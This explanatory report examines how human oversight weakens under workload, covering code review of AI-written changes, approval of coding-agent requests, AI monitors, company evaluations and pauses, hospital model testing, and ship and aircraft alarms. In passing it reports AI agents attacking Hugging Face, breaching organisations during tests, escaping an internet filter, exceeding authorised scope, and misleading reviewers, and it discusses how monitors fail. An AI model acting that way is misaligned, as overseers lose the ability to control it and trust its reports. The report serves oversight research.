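| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its early 2025 level. The company's number of changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The median length of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61.

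For every 100 changes before, there were about 310 after. Changes without any human review rose from about 11 to 99, while those with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65. Commented reviews grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers, and far more slowly than the number of changes.

The company first accumulated a backlog and then let more changes bypass human review. When delays were at their worst, the slowest tenth of changes that received a human comment took at least 114 hours from first draft to merging. In 2026 the slowest tenth still took at least about 73 hours, compared with 63 before the surge. Average delays across the company fell because fewer changes went through human review, not because reviewers cleared the queue faster.

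Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say. He and colleagues did not measure reading time. They found no sign that reviewers treated AI-written changes more carelessly than others. Among changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written got about 9% more human comments and were no less likely to get a human review. The larger volume of changes seems to have reduced the attention that all changes received.

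Research on other software projects has produced mixed findings about how closely people review AI-written changes. Bodkin and colleagues examined code repositories from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes that people made with AI in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human changes, though changes from all five were merged faster than human ones.

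### Why stable revert rates don't settle the question

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of reverts, which undo changes after they are merged, stayed flat or fell slightly. One might expect it to have risen if reviewers had become careless. The share of proposed changes that were merged was also fairly stable, falling from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out a slower or hidden one.

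The merge rate is weak evidence of review quality, because lenient reviewers would also merge most changes. Reverts are better evidence, but developers revert only the faulty changes they notice. If 4 of every 100 changes are faulty and developers notice half of them, they revert 2. If the number of faulty changes later rises to 6 but developers notice only a third of them, they still revert 2. When fewer people read the code, faults could become more common and developers could notice a smaller share of them.

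Reverts are also a poor measure of rare, serious faults. If the share of changes that leak customers' data doubled from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the revert rate would hardly move. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. At the company, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times after developers adopted AI and used it heavily, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. But after allowing for developers being busier in general, they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

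The flat revert rate might also mean that automated reviewers caught what people now missed, or that human reviewers had never caught many faults. To find out, the company could have experts examine a random sample of merged changes from before and after the surge.

### Review inside AI companies

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed how an AI company might oversee its own coding agents. One of the four authors is at the University of Oxford, one is at the nonprofit SaferAI, and two are independent. They reconstructed a typical company from public documents and applied three methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The methods are used to find accidents that can happen even when every part of a system works as designed.

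A monitor's warning may come too late for the person reviewing the code. Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitors that examine an agent's work after the session ends, so a reviewer may already have merged the change. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI's monitoring results arrive about 30 minutes later and that people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week. A reviewer who copes with a long queue by reading faster is more likely to approve a change before the monitor has assessed it.

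A reviewer may also rely too much on the explanation that the agent submits with its code. Carlucci and colleagues argue that the explanation shapes what the reviewer expects to find, so she checks whether the code matches it instead of judging the code independently. For example, the shop's agent might describe the deleted access check as "removing a redundant lookup to speed up the page", and the developer would see a line removed, as described. Carlucci and colleagues think this would affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time, much as pilots who expect a switch to be set correctly can look at it and miss that it is wrong.

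Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an AI reviewer that checks the commands of the company's coding agent. The reviewer performed worse on a set of risky actions when it could read the agent's messages and tool outputs. Anthropic therefore hides both from the reviewer, partly so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

Carlucci and colleagues also found four duties for which the public documents name nobody:

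- keeping the rules on agents' access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them each quarter
- pausing or restricting a model
- reporting incidents

The documents name someone who can temporarily extend a model's use before an audit is complete, but no one who can reduce that use. The companies may have assigned this responsibility without saying so publicly. If they haven't, a reviewer who finds something alarming may not know who can stop the model.

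Carlucci and colleagues did not observe any company, so their analysis describes how work is supposed to happen. They expect several checks to weaken at once as the volume of changes grows, because the same reviewers will have more to review while managers grant exceptions and remove alerts that seem useless. Data from He and colleagues fit the prediction about reviewers, but come from an ordinary software company rather than an AI developer.

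### Approving an agent's requests

Reviewers of finished code can miss what an agent did while writing it, such as deleting data or reading a password file. Many coding agents therefore ask for permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic had earlier reported 93%.

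Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users seem more critical of larger decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips individual approval requests.

Anthropic had an outside vendor test how often people catch a dangerous request, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

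The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Their own code was not at risk, so they might have been more careful with real projects. The decline over a session may also have causes other than fatigue. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests, they would make up more of the later group. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make its automated check the default.

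The experiment tested the effect of repetition, not deadlines. The 1993 flight simulation, in which people missed automation failures only when they had other work to do, is closer to a busy developer's situation. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that time pressure was one of the factors affecting how closely they supervised agents. One interviewee complained that agents lose their speed advantage if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

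Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers probably overstate how careful people are.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited agents' actions, so most would have little to examine if an approval turned out to be a mistake.

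Developers who knew about the risks did not seem to review agents' actions more carefully. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much each developer used agents. The sample was not representative and the survey can't show what caused the difference, but it gives little reason to think that warning developers would be enough.

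The requests can also be hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in current products show only the raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but the file could contain any instructions. To know what she was approving, a developer would have to open the file and read it, which takes far longer than clicking to approve.

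### Whether AI reviewers remove the bottleneck

One reply is that AI can do the reviewing too, since an automated reviewer doesn't tire and a company can run as many copies as it can pay for. The evidence supports much of this argument. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated review grew to cover 84% of changes. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline over a session.

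Adding the human testers to the automated check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%, because the testers refused just 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. The two tended to miss the same commands. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

The automated check did worse on real cases. When Anthropic tested it on 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The check may be much better than a person who approves requests without reading them carefully, but still worse than one who reads each request properly.

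An automated reviewer also creates work for people if they have to judge its alerts. Anthropic's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Suppose a large company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. With Anthropic's error rates, the check would flag 83 dangerous actions and about 4,000 harmless ones, so only 2% of the alerts would be correct. Judging them all, at three minutes each, would occupy about 26 people full time. The reviewers might begin to dismiss alerts by habit, like users who approve every request.

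Srikumar and Nguyen compare reviewing AI systems with computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important ones. METR lists a human reviewer wrongly clearing an alert as one way a monitor can fail, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to the ExploitGym agents in June but advised that the test could continue.

Anthropic's product avoids most of this work by sending blocked actions back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the task. A person usually has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. False alarms therefore cause little disruption, but people make fewer of the decisions, and nobody is asked to approve the dangerous actions that the check fails to block.

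*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action of an agent on a long task. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. He et al. similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review.

If the shop's agents submit 12 changes an hour, the shop might send the developer only those that affect logins, payments or access to customers' data. If these are a third of the total, she receives four an hour and can again spend 12 minutes on each. But the shop would have to select them by what the code does, not by the task the agent was given, because the change that exposed customers' orders began as a request to speed up a slow page.

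## Are AI evaluations cut when time or money is short?

Evaluation can suffer when time is short, much as code review does. A thorough test takes time and money, and a product can usually go into use without one. US hospitals provide some evidence. Many use predictive models to estimate, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate or miss an appointment, and each hospital can largely choose whether to test a model on its own patients.

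### Testing in hospitals

Nong and colleagues (Health Affairs, January 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested for bias, such as higher error rates for some groups of patients.

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, compared the 2023 survey with the next one. They found that 63% of hospitals using the models in 2023 had tested all or most of them for accuracy, and 80% had tested at least a few. The 61% figure therefore probably leaves out hospitals that tested only some of their models. The table shows the share that tested all or most.

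| Hospitals using predictive models | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 71% | 44% | 57% |
| Part of a larger system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |

Testing became more common overall, but not at independent hospitals, and the gap in accuracy testing between them and other hospitals grew from 22 percentage points to 35. The hospitals reported this themselves, and only about half of those surveyed in 2024 replied. At 15% of hospitals, the person answering, typically the chief information officer, did not know whether anyone had tested the models for accuracy.

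Nong and colleagues also found more testing at hospitals with high operating margins and at those that built their own models. Money may not be the only reason, since a hospital that can build a model also has staff who know how to test one. Nong says in McDill (2025), *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, that hospitals with fewer resources buy off-the-shelf models that may have been designed for very different patients. Testing therefore seems to be least common where a model is most likely to fail. The harm is limited because only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive models in 2024, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger systems.

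Hospitals using predictive models for billing or outpatient follow-up were less likely to report testing them locally than hospitals using them to predict risks to inpatients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Billing was the fastest-growing use, rising from 36% to 61% of these hospitals in a year.

### What a local test can reveal

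Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of health record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers often measure a sepsis prediction model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three independent studies of 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65.

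One of those studies, at the University of Michigan in 2021, found an AUROC of 0.63. At the study's alert threshold, the model identified a third of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct. For every 1,000 patients, the model would have flagged 22 of the roughly 66 with sepsis, missed the other 44, and falsely flagged about 160 patients without it.

Epic's figures may still have been right for its three sites, but a good result at one hospital is weak evidence of how the model will perform at another. Independent results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. In one study of nine hospitals, they ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

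Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it outperformed the old model at every site.

Local tests were still useful, because the threshold at which the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at one hospital and 37 at another. The first hospital would have missed many more cases if it had used the second's threshold. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model. A hospital that has never tested that model has no figures of its own to justify replacing it.

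### Shorter tests at AI developers

A hospital that skips its own test can still read about results elsewhere, but before a company releases a new AI model, the public can rely only on tests that the company runs or allows.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automation had made testing more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

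When a test is a fixed set of questions, automating it can save time without weakening it. It is less clear that automation can replace an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing.

The newspaper also reported concerns that companies often tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one they released. OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside testers of its o3 model had received both early versions and the final candidates. Access to the final version is useful only if testers have enough time with it.

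Testing may also need more time than it used to. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary for more reasons when testers move from a single model to a system of several agents. A company that spent the same number of days testing each new model would probably learn less and less about how it behaves.

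Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company tested a model at all. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, the accompanying document did not mention any safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* said the company might have run tests without publishing the results. It said the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but DeepSeek had published the model's parameters, so it could not withdraw the model if it proved dangerous after all.

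The same difficulty affects research on whether companies keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on commitments they had made from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The scores were based only on what companies had disclosed, so a low score may mean that a company broke its promises or that it kept them without disclosing it.

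### Policies that allow exceptions

Some AI companies have written policies on which tests and safeguards a model needs. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

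OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards can do less to reduce the danger once a rival's unprotected system is available. If criminals can get the same help from that system, a refusal from OpenAI's model may protect few people.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

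Both arguments have some force. A pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on, and a stated exception is more honest than a promise the company expects to break. OpenAI's conditions would also make any use of its exception public.

Anthropic's policy gives it the most freedom to continue when competition is closest, which is also when testing time is likely to be short. Air traffic controllers may similarly omit traffic advisories when the sky is crowded. OpenAI's exception depends on a rival's safeguards, and OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met. If three companies had the same exception and one released a dangerous model with no safeguards, the other two could reduce theirs to slightly more than none, provided each concluded that this would not meaningfully add to the risk.

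### The pauses of 2026

AI companies also chose to hold back some work in 2026. The table is based on announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic and reports by Axios, the Press Trust of India and Reuters. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

| Made public in 2026 | What the company held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for models it meant to release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
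| 31 August | Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | Its models' breaches of three organisations during misconfigured tests |
| By 25 September | OpenAI paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent's escape past an internet filter during training on 20 September |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

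The companies gave up time in a commercial race when they paused, which is evidence that they can restrain themselves. But the first three pauses followed incidents. OpenAI could also have stopped in June, when its staff let the ExploitGym tests continue after an alert. By August the attack on Hugging Face was public, and the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI companies. According to Axios, that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. It is hard to know how much the companies would have done without that pressure.

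OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for discretion, because a test prompted it before customers had the model. But the decision followed a summer of incidents, and OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so the delay probably cost it less than if it had had nothing new to sell.

The public record may also make discretion look worse than it is. A company that delays a model after a bad test has little reason to announce it. Outsiders can see that these companies stopped work after serious incidents, but not how often they do so over a bad test result when there has been no incident.

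Anthropic also reduced evaluation for a reason other than time or money when it halted tests that had become dangerous. Stopping them was reasonable, but outsiders had less opportunity to test its models' hacking abilities until the tests resumed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI and promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. He said outside evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

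On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to:

- control and monitor its models during training and use
- have an internal team check that the controls work
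- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them
- have an independent board committee oversee the controls and see that problems are fixed

The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The companies are to meet regularly and develop standards themselves. Each company can therefore choose its evaluator and negotiate what the evaluator may see.

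Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays for the work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR avoids part of this problem by accepting no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

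Publication was harder to settle. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, to protect trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports.

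Both companies have since announced terms. On 15 October Anthropic said that METR staff had begun work in its offices, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes their access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, which are the most detailed.

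| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of staff who assess the models' risks, except for customer data, lawyers' advice and model designs | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not pre-approved |
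| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what staff tell it |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories agreed in advance; METR may say publicly if they are excessive | Confidential information, including evidence for findings, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect |

### What the companies still control

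OpenAI's programme gives outsiders much more access than an ordinary test before release, but less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages. Without those messages, an evaluator would have found it harder to learn that an OpenAI team had noticed the agents' message board in May. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It also said evaluators may ask to speak to other staff.

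METR will look at alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI acknowledged that this evaluation would be less extensive than METR had proposed, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. Goodfire will publish what it learns, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

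Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions is an improvement on the summer's review by METR and Redwood, who could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. It is also an improvement on METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR could not publish without approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team.

Staff may be reluctant to talk to evaluators even when the rules allow it. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

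Evaluators can run short of time as well. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack initially had two days at OpenAI, later extended to six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Mother Jones quotes one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, saying the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Apollo has four months, which should allow more careful work, but it has to assess both how OpenAI trains its models and how OpenAI uses them internally.

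Evaluators with enough access can publish unwelcome findings. In May METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, a staff survey that Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. But METR could not require Anthropic to do a better survey or to wait for its results. The accord makes a committee of the company's own board responsible for seeing that problems are fixed.

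## Did compulsory warning devices and recorders make transport safer?

Anthropic and OpenAI could negotiate over what their evaluators might see and publish because no law settled the matter. Transport regulators have often removed this kind of choice by making safeguards compulsory, such as devices that warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground, alarms that sound if a ship's officer stops responding, and recorders that capture sound in an aircraft's cockpit. Airliners now fly into the ground much less often than they did in the late 1990s. But ships still run aground with the alarm off, and investigators still lose cockpit recordings they need.

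### Terrain warnings in aircraft

In a controlled flight into terrain, a qualified crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle, apparently without noticing the danger. On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 descended too early in poor visibility and hit a mountain about 25 miles west of Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. According to AOPA's *Enhanced ground proximity warning systems come of age*, the crash was the latest in a long string of similar accidents. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which warns pilots when they are dangerously close to the ground.

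Studies in the early 1970s found that the device could have prevented many of these accidents, but US airlines could choose to fly without it. The FAA made it compulsory for them in 1974.

The early devices used a radio altimeter, which measures an aircraft's height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. They warned the pilots if the ground was getting closer too quickly. Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety* explains that the devices could not look ahead, so the warning came too late if the aircraft was approaching a steep mountainside.

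A device that measures only the ground below can also give false alarms. If the normal route to a runway crosses a ridge, the rapidly rising ground can trigger a warning even when the aircraft will clear the ridge safely. Engineers could make the device less sensitive, but it would then warn even later about a mountain in the aircraft's path. If they leave it as it is, pilots may hear so many false alarms that they hesitate when one is real.

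In the 1990s manufacturers introduced an enhanced version that uses satellite navigation to locate the aircraft on a worldwide map of terrain and obstacles. It can warn earlier about a mountain ahead and distinguish it from a ridge the aircraft will clear. In March 2000 the FAA began requiring systems of this type on most turbine-powered aircraft with six or more passenger seats.

### Whether the device deserves the credit

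The rate of airline accidents in which crews unknowingly fly a working aircraft into the ground fell sharply after enhanced ground proximity warning systems appeared. NBAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS)* cites a 2020 Airbus study that found an 89% fall, from 0.18 accidents per million flight hours in 1999 to 0.02. Uniting Aviation, the magazine of the UN's civil aviation agency, reports a sevenfold fall since 1998 and says almost 99% of flights now have some form of terrain warning.

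These figures are weak evidence of the 1974 rule's effect, because by 1999 US airliners had carried the older device for more than twenty years. They mostly reflect the addition of the map and the spread of the devices to other countries. *Did Technology Improve Safety?*, which covers a longer period, found that accidents of this kind had risen substantially as aviation grew, and that the situation improved after the device became mandatory on commercial aircraft.

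The FAA made other changes at about the same time. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, before investigators published their report on TWA flight 514, the FAA had ordered the creation of an incident reporting system and new requirements for pilots and controllers on the type of approach the crew had been flying. A simple comparison of accidents before and after 1974 would reflect the effects of all three measures, not just the warning device.

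Aircraft without the device offer another comparison. The requirement never covered all of general aviation, which includes private flying and has accounted for most of these accidents. But private pilots often fly alone and have less training than airline crews, so they would probably have more accidents even with the same equipment.

The best evidence comes from Potter's *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (2006), which reported for the FAA that no US-registered aeroplane with the enhanced system had yet had an accident of this kind. The system also warns crews that the ground is close, which the crews in these accidents had not known. It therefore probably prevented many accidents. Some airlines would have bought it without a rule, so the rule mattered most for those that would not have.

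### Watch alarms on ships

A ship's officer may spend four hours at night on the bridge with an autopilot steering. The bridge watch alarm, formally the bridge navigational watch alarm system, is meant to detect if the officer falls asleep, becomes ill or leaves. He must press a button or use certain other equipment at intervals, which can be set between 3 and 12 minutes. If he does not, a light comes on. The alarm then sounds in three stages:

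- on the bridge, 15 seconds after the light
- in the cabin of the master or a backup officer, 15 seconds later
- where other crew members can hear it, 90 seconds after that

Even with the longest interval, the master should hear the alarm within about twelve and a half minutes of the officer's last response.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, first made the alarm compulsory in June 2009. For ships built after 1 July 2011, the rule covered passenger ships of any size and cargo ships over 150 gross tons, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO to Require Bridge Watch Alarm Systems* (2011). Existing ships had staggered deadlines, and the smallest cargo ships covered had until their first survey after 1 July 2014 to fit the alarm.

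IMO's *Resolution MSC.282(86)* also requires the alarm to be in operation "whenever the ship is underway at sea". But the IMO's technical standard, in a copy published by the Hong Kong Marine Department, allows the master to inhibit the alarm. It also allows an automatic mode, in which the alarm runs only when the autopilot or a similar system is engaged.

In 2014 the IMO pointed out that the alarm's automatic mode was inconsistent with the duty to keep the alarm on throughout a voyage, as the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MIN 488* explains. Ships still need a way to turn the alarm off in port, and the IEC's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2026), a draft technical standard, keeps a manual "off" setting. The draft restricts access to the settings, but people with access can still turn the alarm off at sea.

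### Asleep on the BBC Marmara

At 03:32 on 25 July 2021 the cargo ship BBC Marmara ran aground on Eilean Trodday, an island off the west coast of Scotland. The second officer was alone on the bridge and asleep after drinking with other crew members. Nobody was hurt, but the rocks tore open part of the hull. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) found that the ship's watch alarm worked but was off.

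The crew usually left the alarm off, according to MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of the general cargo vessel* (2023). The master and officers found it a nuisance to have to keep resetting it. The company's rules required the alarm to be on whenever the ship was under way, and an order to that effect hung on the bridge. But the company let the master decide where to keep the key, and he left it on the bridge, where anyone on watch could use it to switch the alarm off.

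The ship's voyage recorder picked up loud snoring on the bridge from 02:48, 44 minutes before the grounding. If the alarm had been switched on and set to its longest interval, and the officer had last responded at 02:48, it would have sounded in the master's cabin by about 03:01. The master would have had about half an hour to reach the bridge and change course. The MAIB concludes only that the grounding might have been averted.

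A lookout could also have woken the officer. The company required one during darkness, and the logbook listed an ordinary seaman as lookout when the ship ran aground, but he was not there. The MAIB found that the crew systematically falsified such records to satisfy inspectors. The crew believed there were too few of them to keep a lookout and do the maintenance, although the ship had twelve crew and the legal minimum was eight. Coastguard staff received an alert that the ship was off the recommended route, but they were busy with a rescue elsewhere and did not call the ship.

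The owner, Briese, had little chance of discovering any of this from its audits. The last one, in October 2020, was done by video because of the pandemic and found nothing wrong. The MAIB thinks an auditor on board would probably have missed the problem too, because ships are rarely at sea during an audit and the lookout records were false. The voyage recorder could have shown whether the alarm was on, but nobody had connected it to the alarm. The IMO required this only for recorders installed from 2 December 2009, and it is unclear when this ship's recorder was installed.

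Briese then began requiring masters to take the key off the bridge or protect the password, which makes the alarm harder to switch off. The company is also connecting alarms to other bridge equipment or to infrared sensors, so that an officer who is moving about or using the radar resets the alarm without pressing a button. This gives officers less reason to switch it off.

### How often crews switch the alarm off

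Other accidents resembled BBC Marmara's. MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023) reviewed 81 investigations completed since June 2009 into groundings, collisions and similar accidents. In 20 of them, an officer had been alone on watch at night or in poor visibility, the crew had disabled the alarm, or both.

The count combines the two failings, so the number of ships with the alarm off could be well below 20. Like other accident reports, these investigations leave out voyages that ended safely, so they cannot show whether the alarm has made groundings rarer. The alarm's steps make it plausible that it works when it is on, but this is weaker evidence than the accident rates for terrain warnings.

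Other investigations found the same weakness before and after the deadlines for existing ships. In February 2013 the cargo ship Douwent ran aground off Norfolk with its officer probably asleep and the alarm off, according to MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel Douwent on Haisborough Sand off Norfolk, England*. On another ship, Danio, the alarm was permanently off and the chief officer had slept for more than three hours before the grounding. YBW's *Cargo ship ran aground after fatigued watch officer fell asleep* reports that he was probably exhausted from alternating six hours on watch with six hours off and doing extra work in port.

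The problem continued once the rule applied to existing ships. MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel Ruyter* (2018) describes a master who left the bridge empty in October 2017 with the alarm off, so the chief officer had no warning that nobody was correcting the ship's course.

In October 2024 the chief officer of the Kairit fell asleep on a voyage from Germany to Britain. The *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025), by Malta's Marine Safety Investigation Unit (MSIU), found that the watch alarm was off. The ship was 1.5 nautical miles off course and heading for the Danish coast, and it avoided grounding only because the master came to the bridge in time, found other alarms ringing, and corrected the course.

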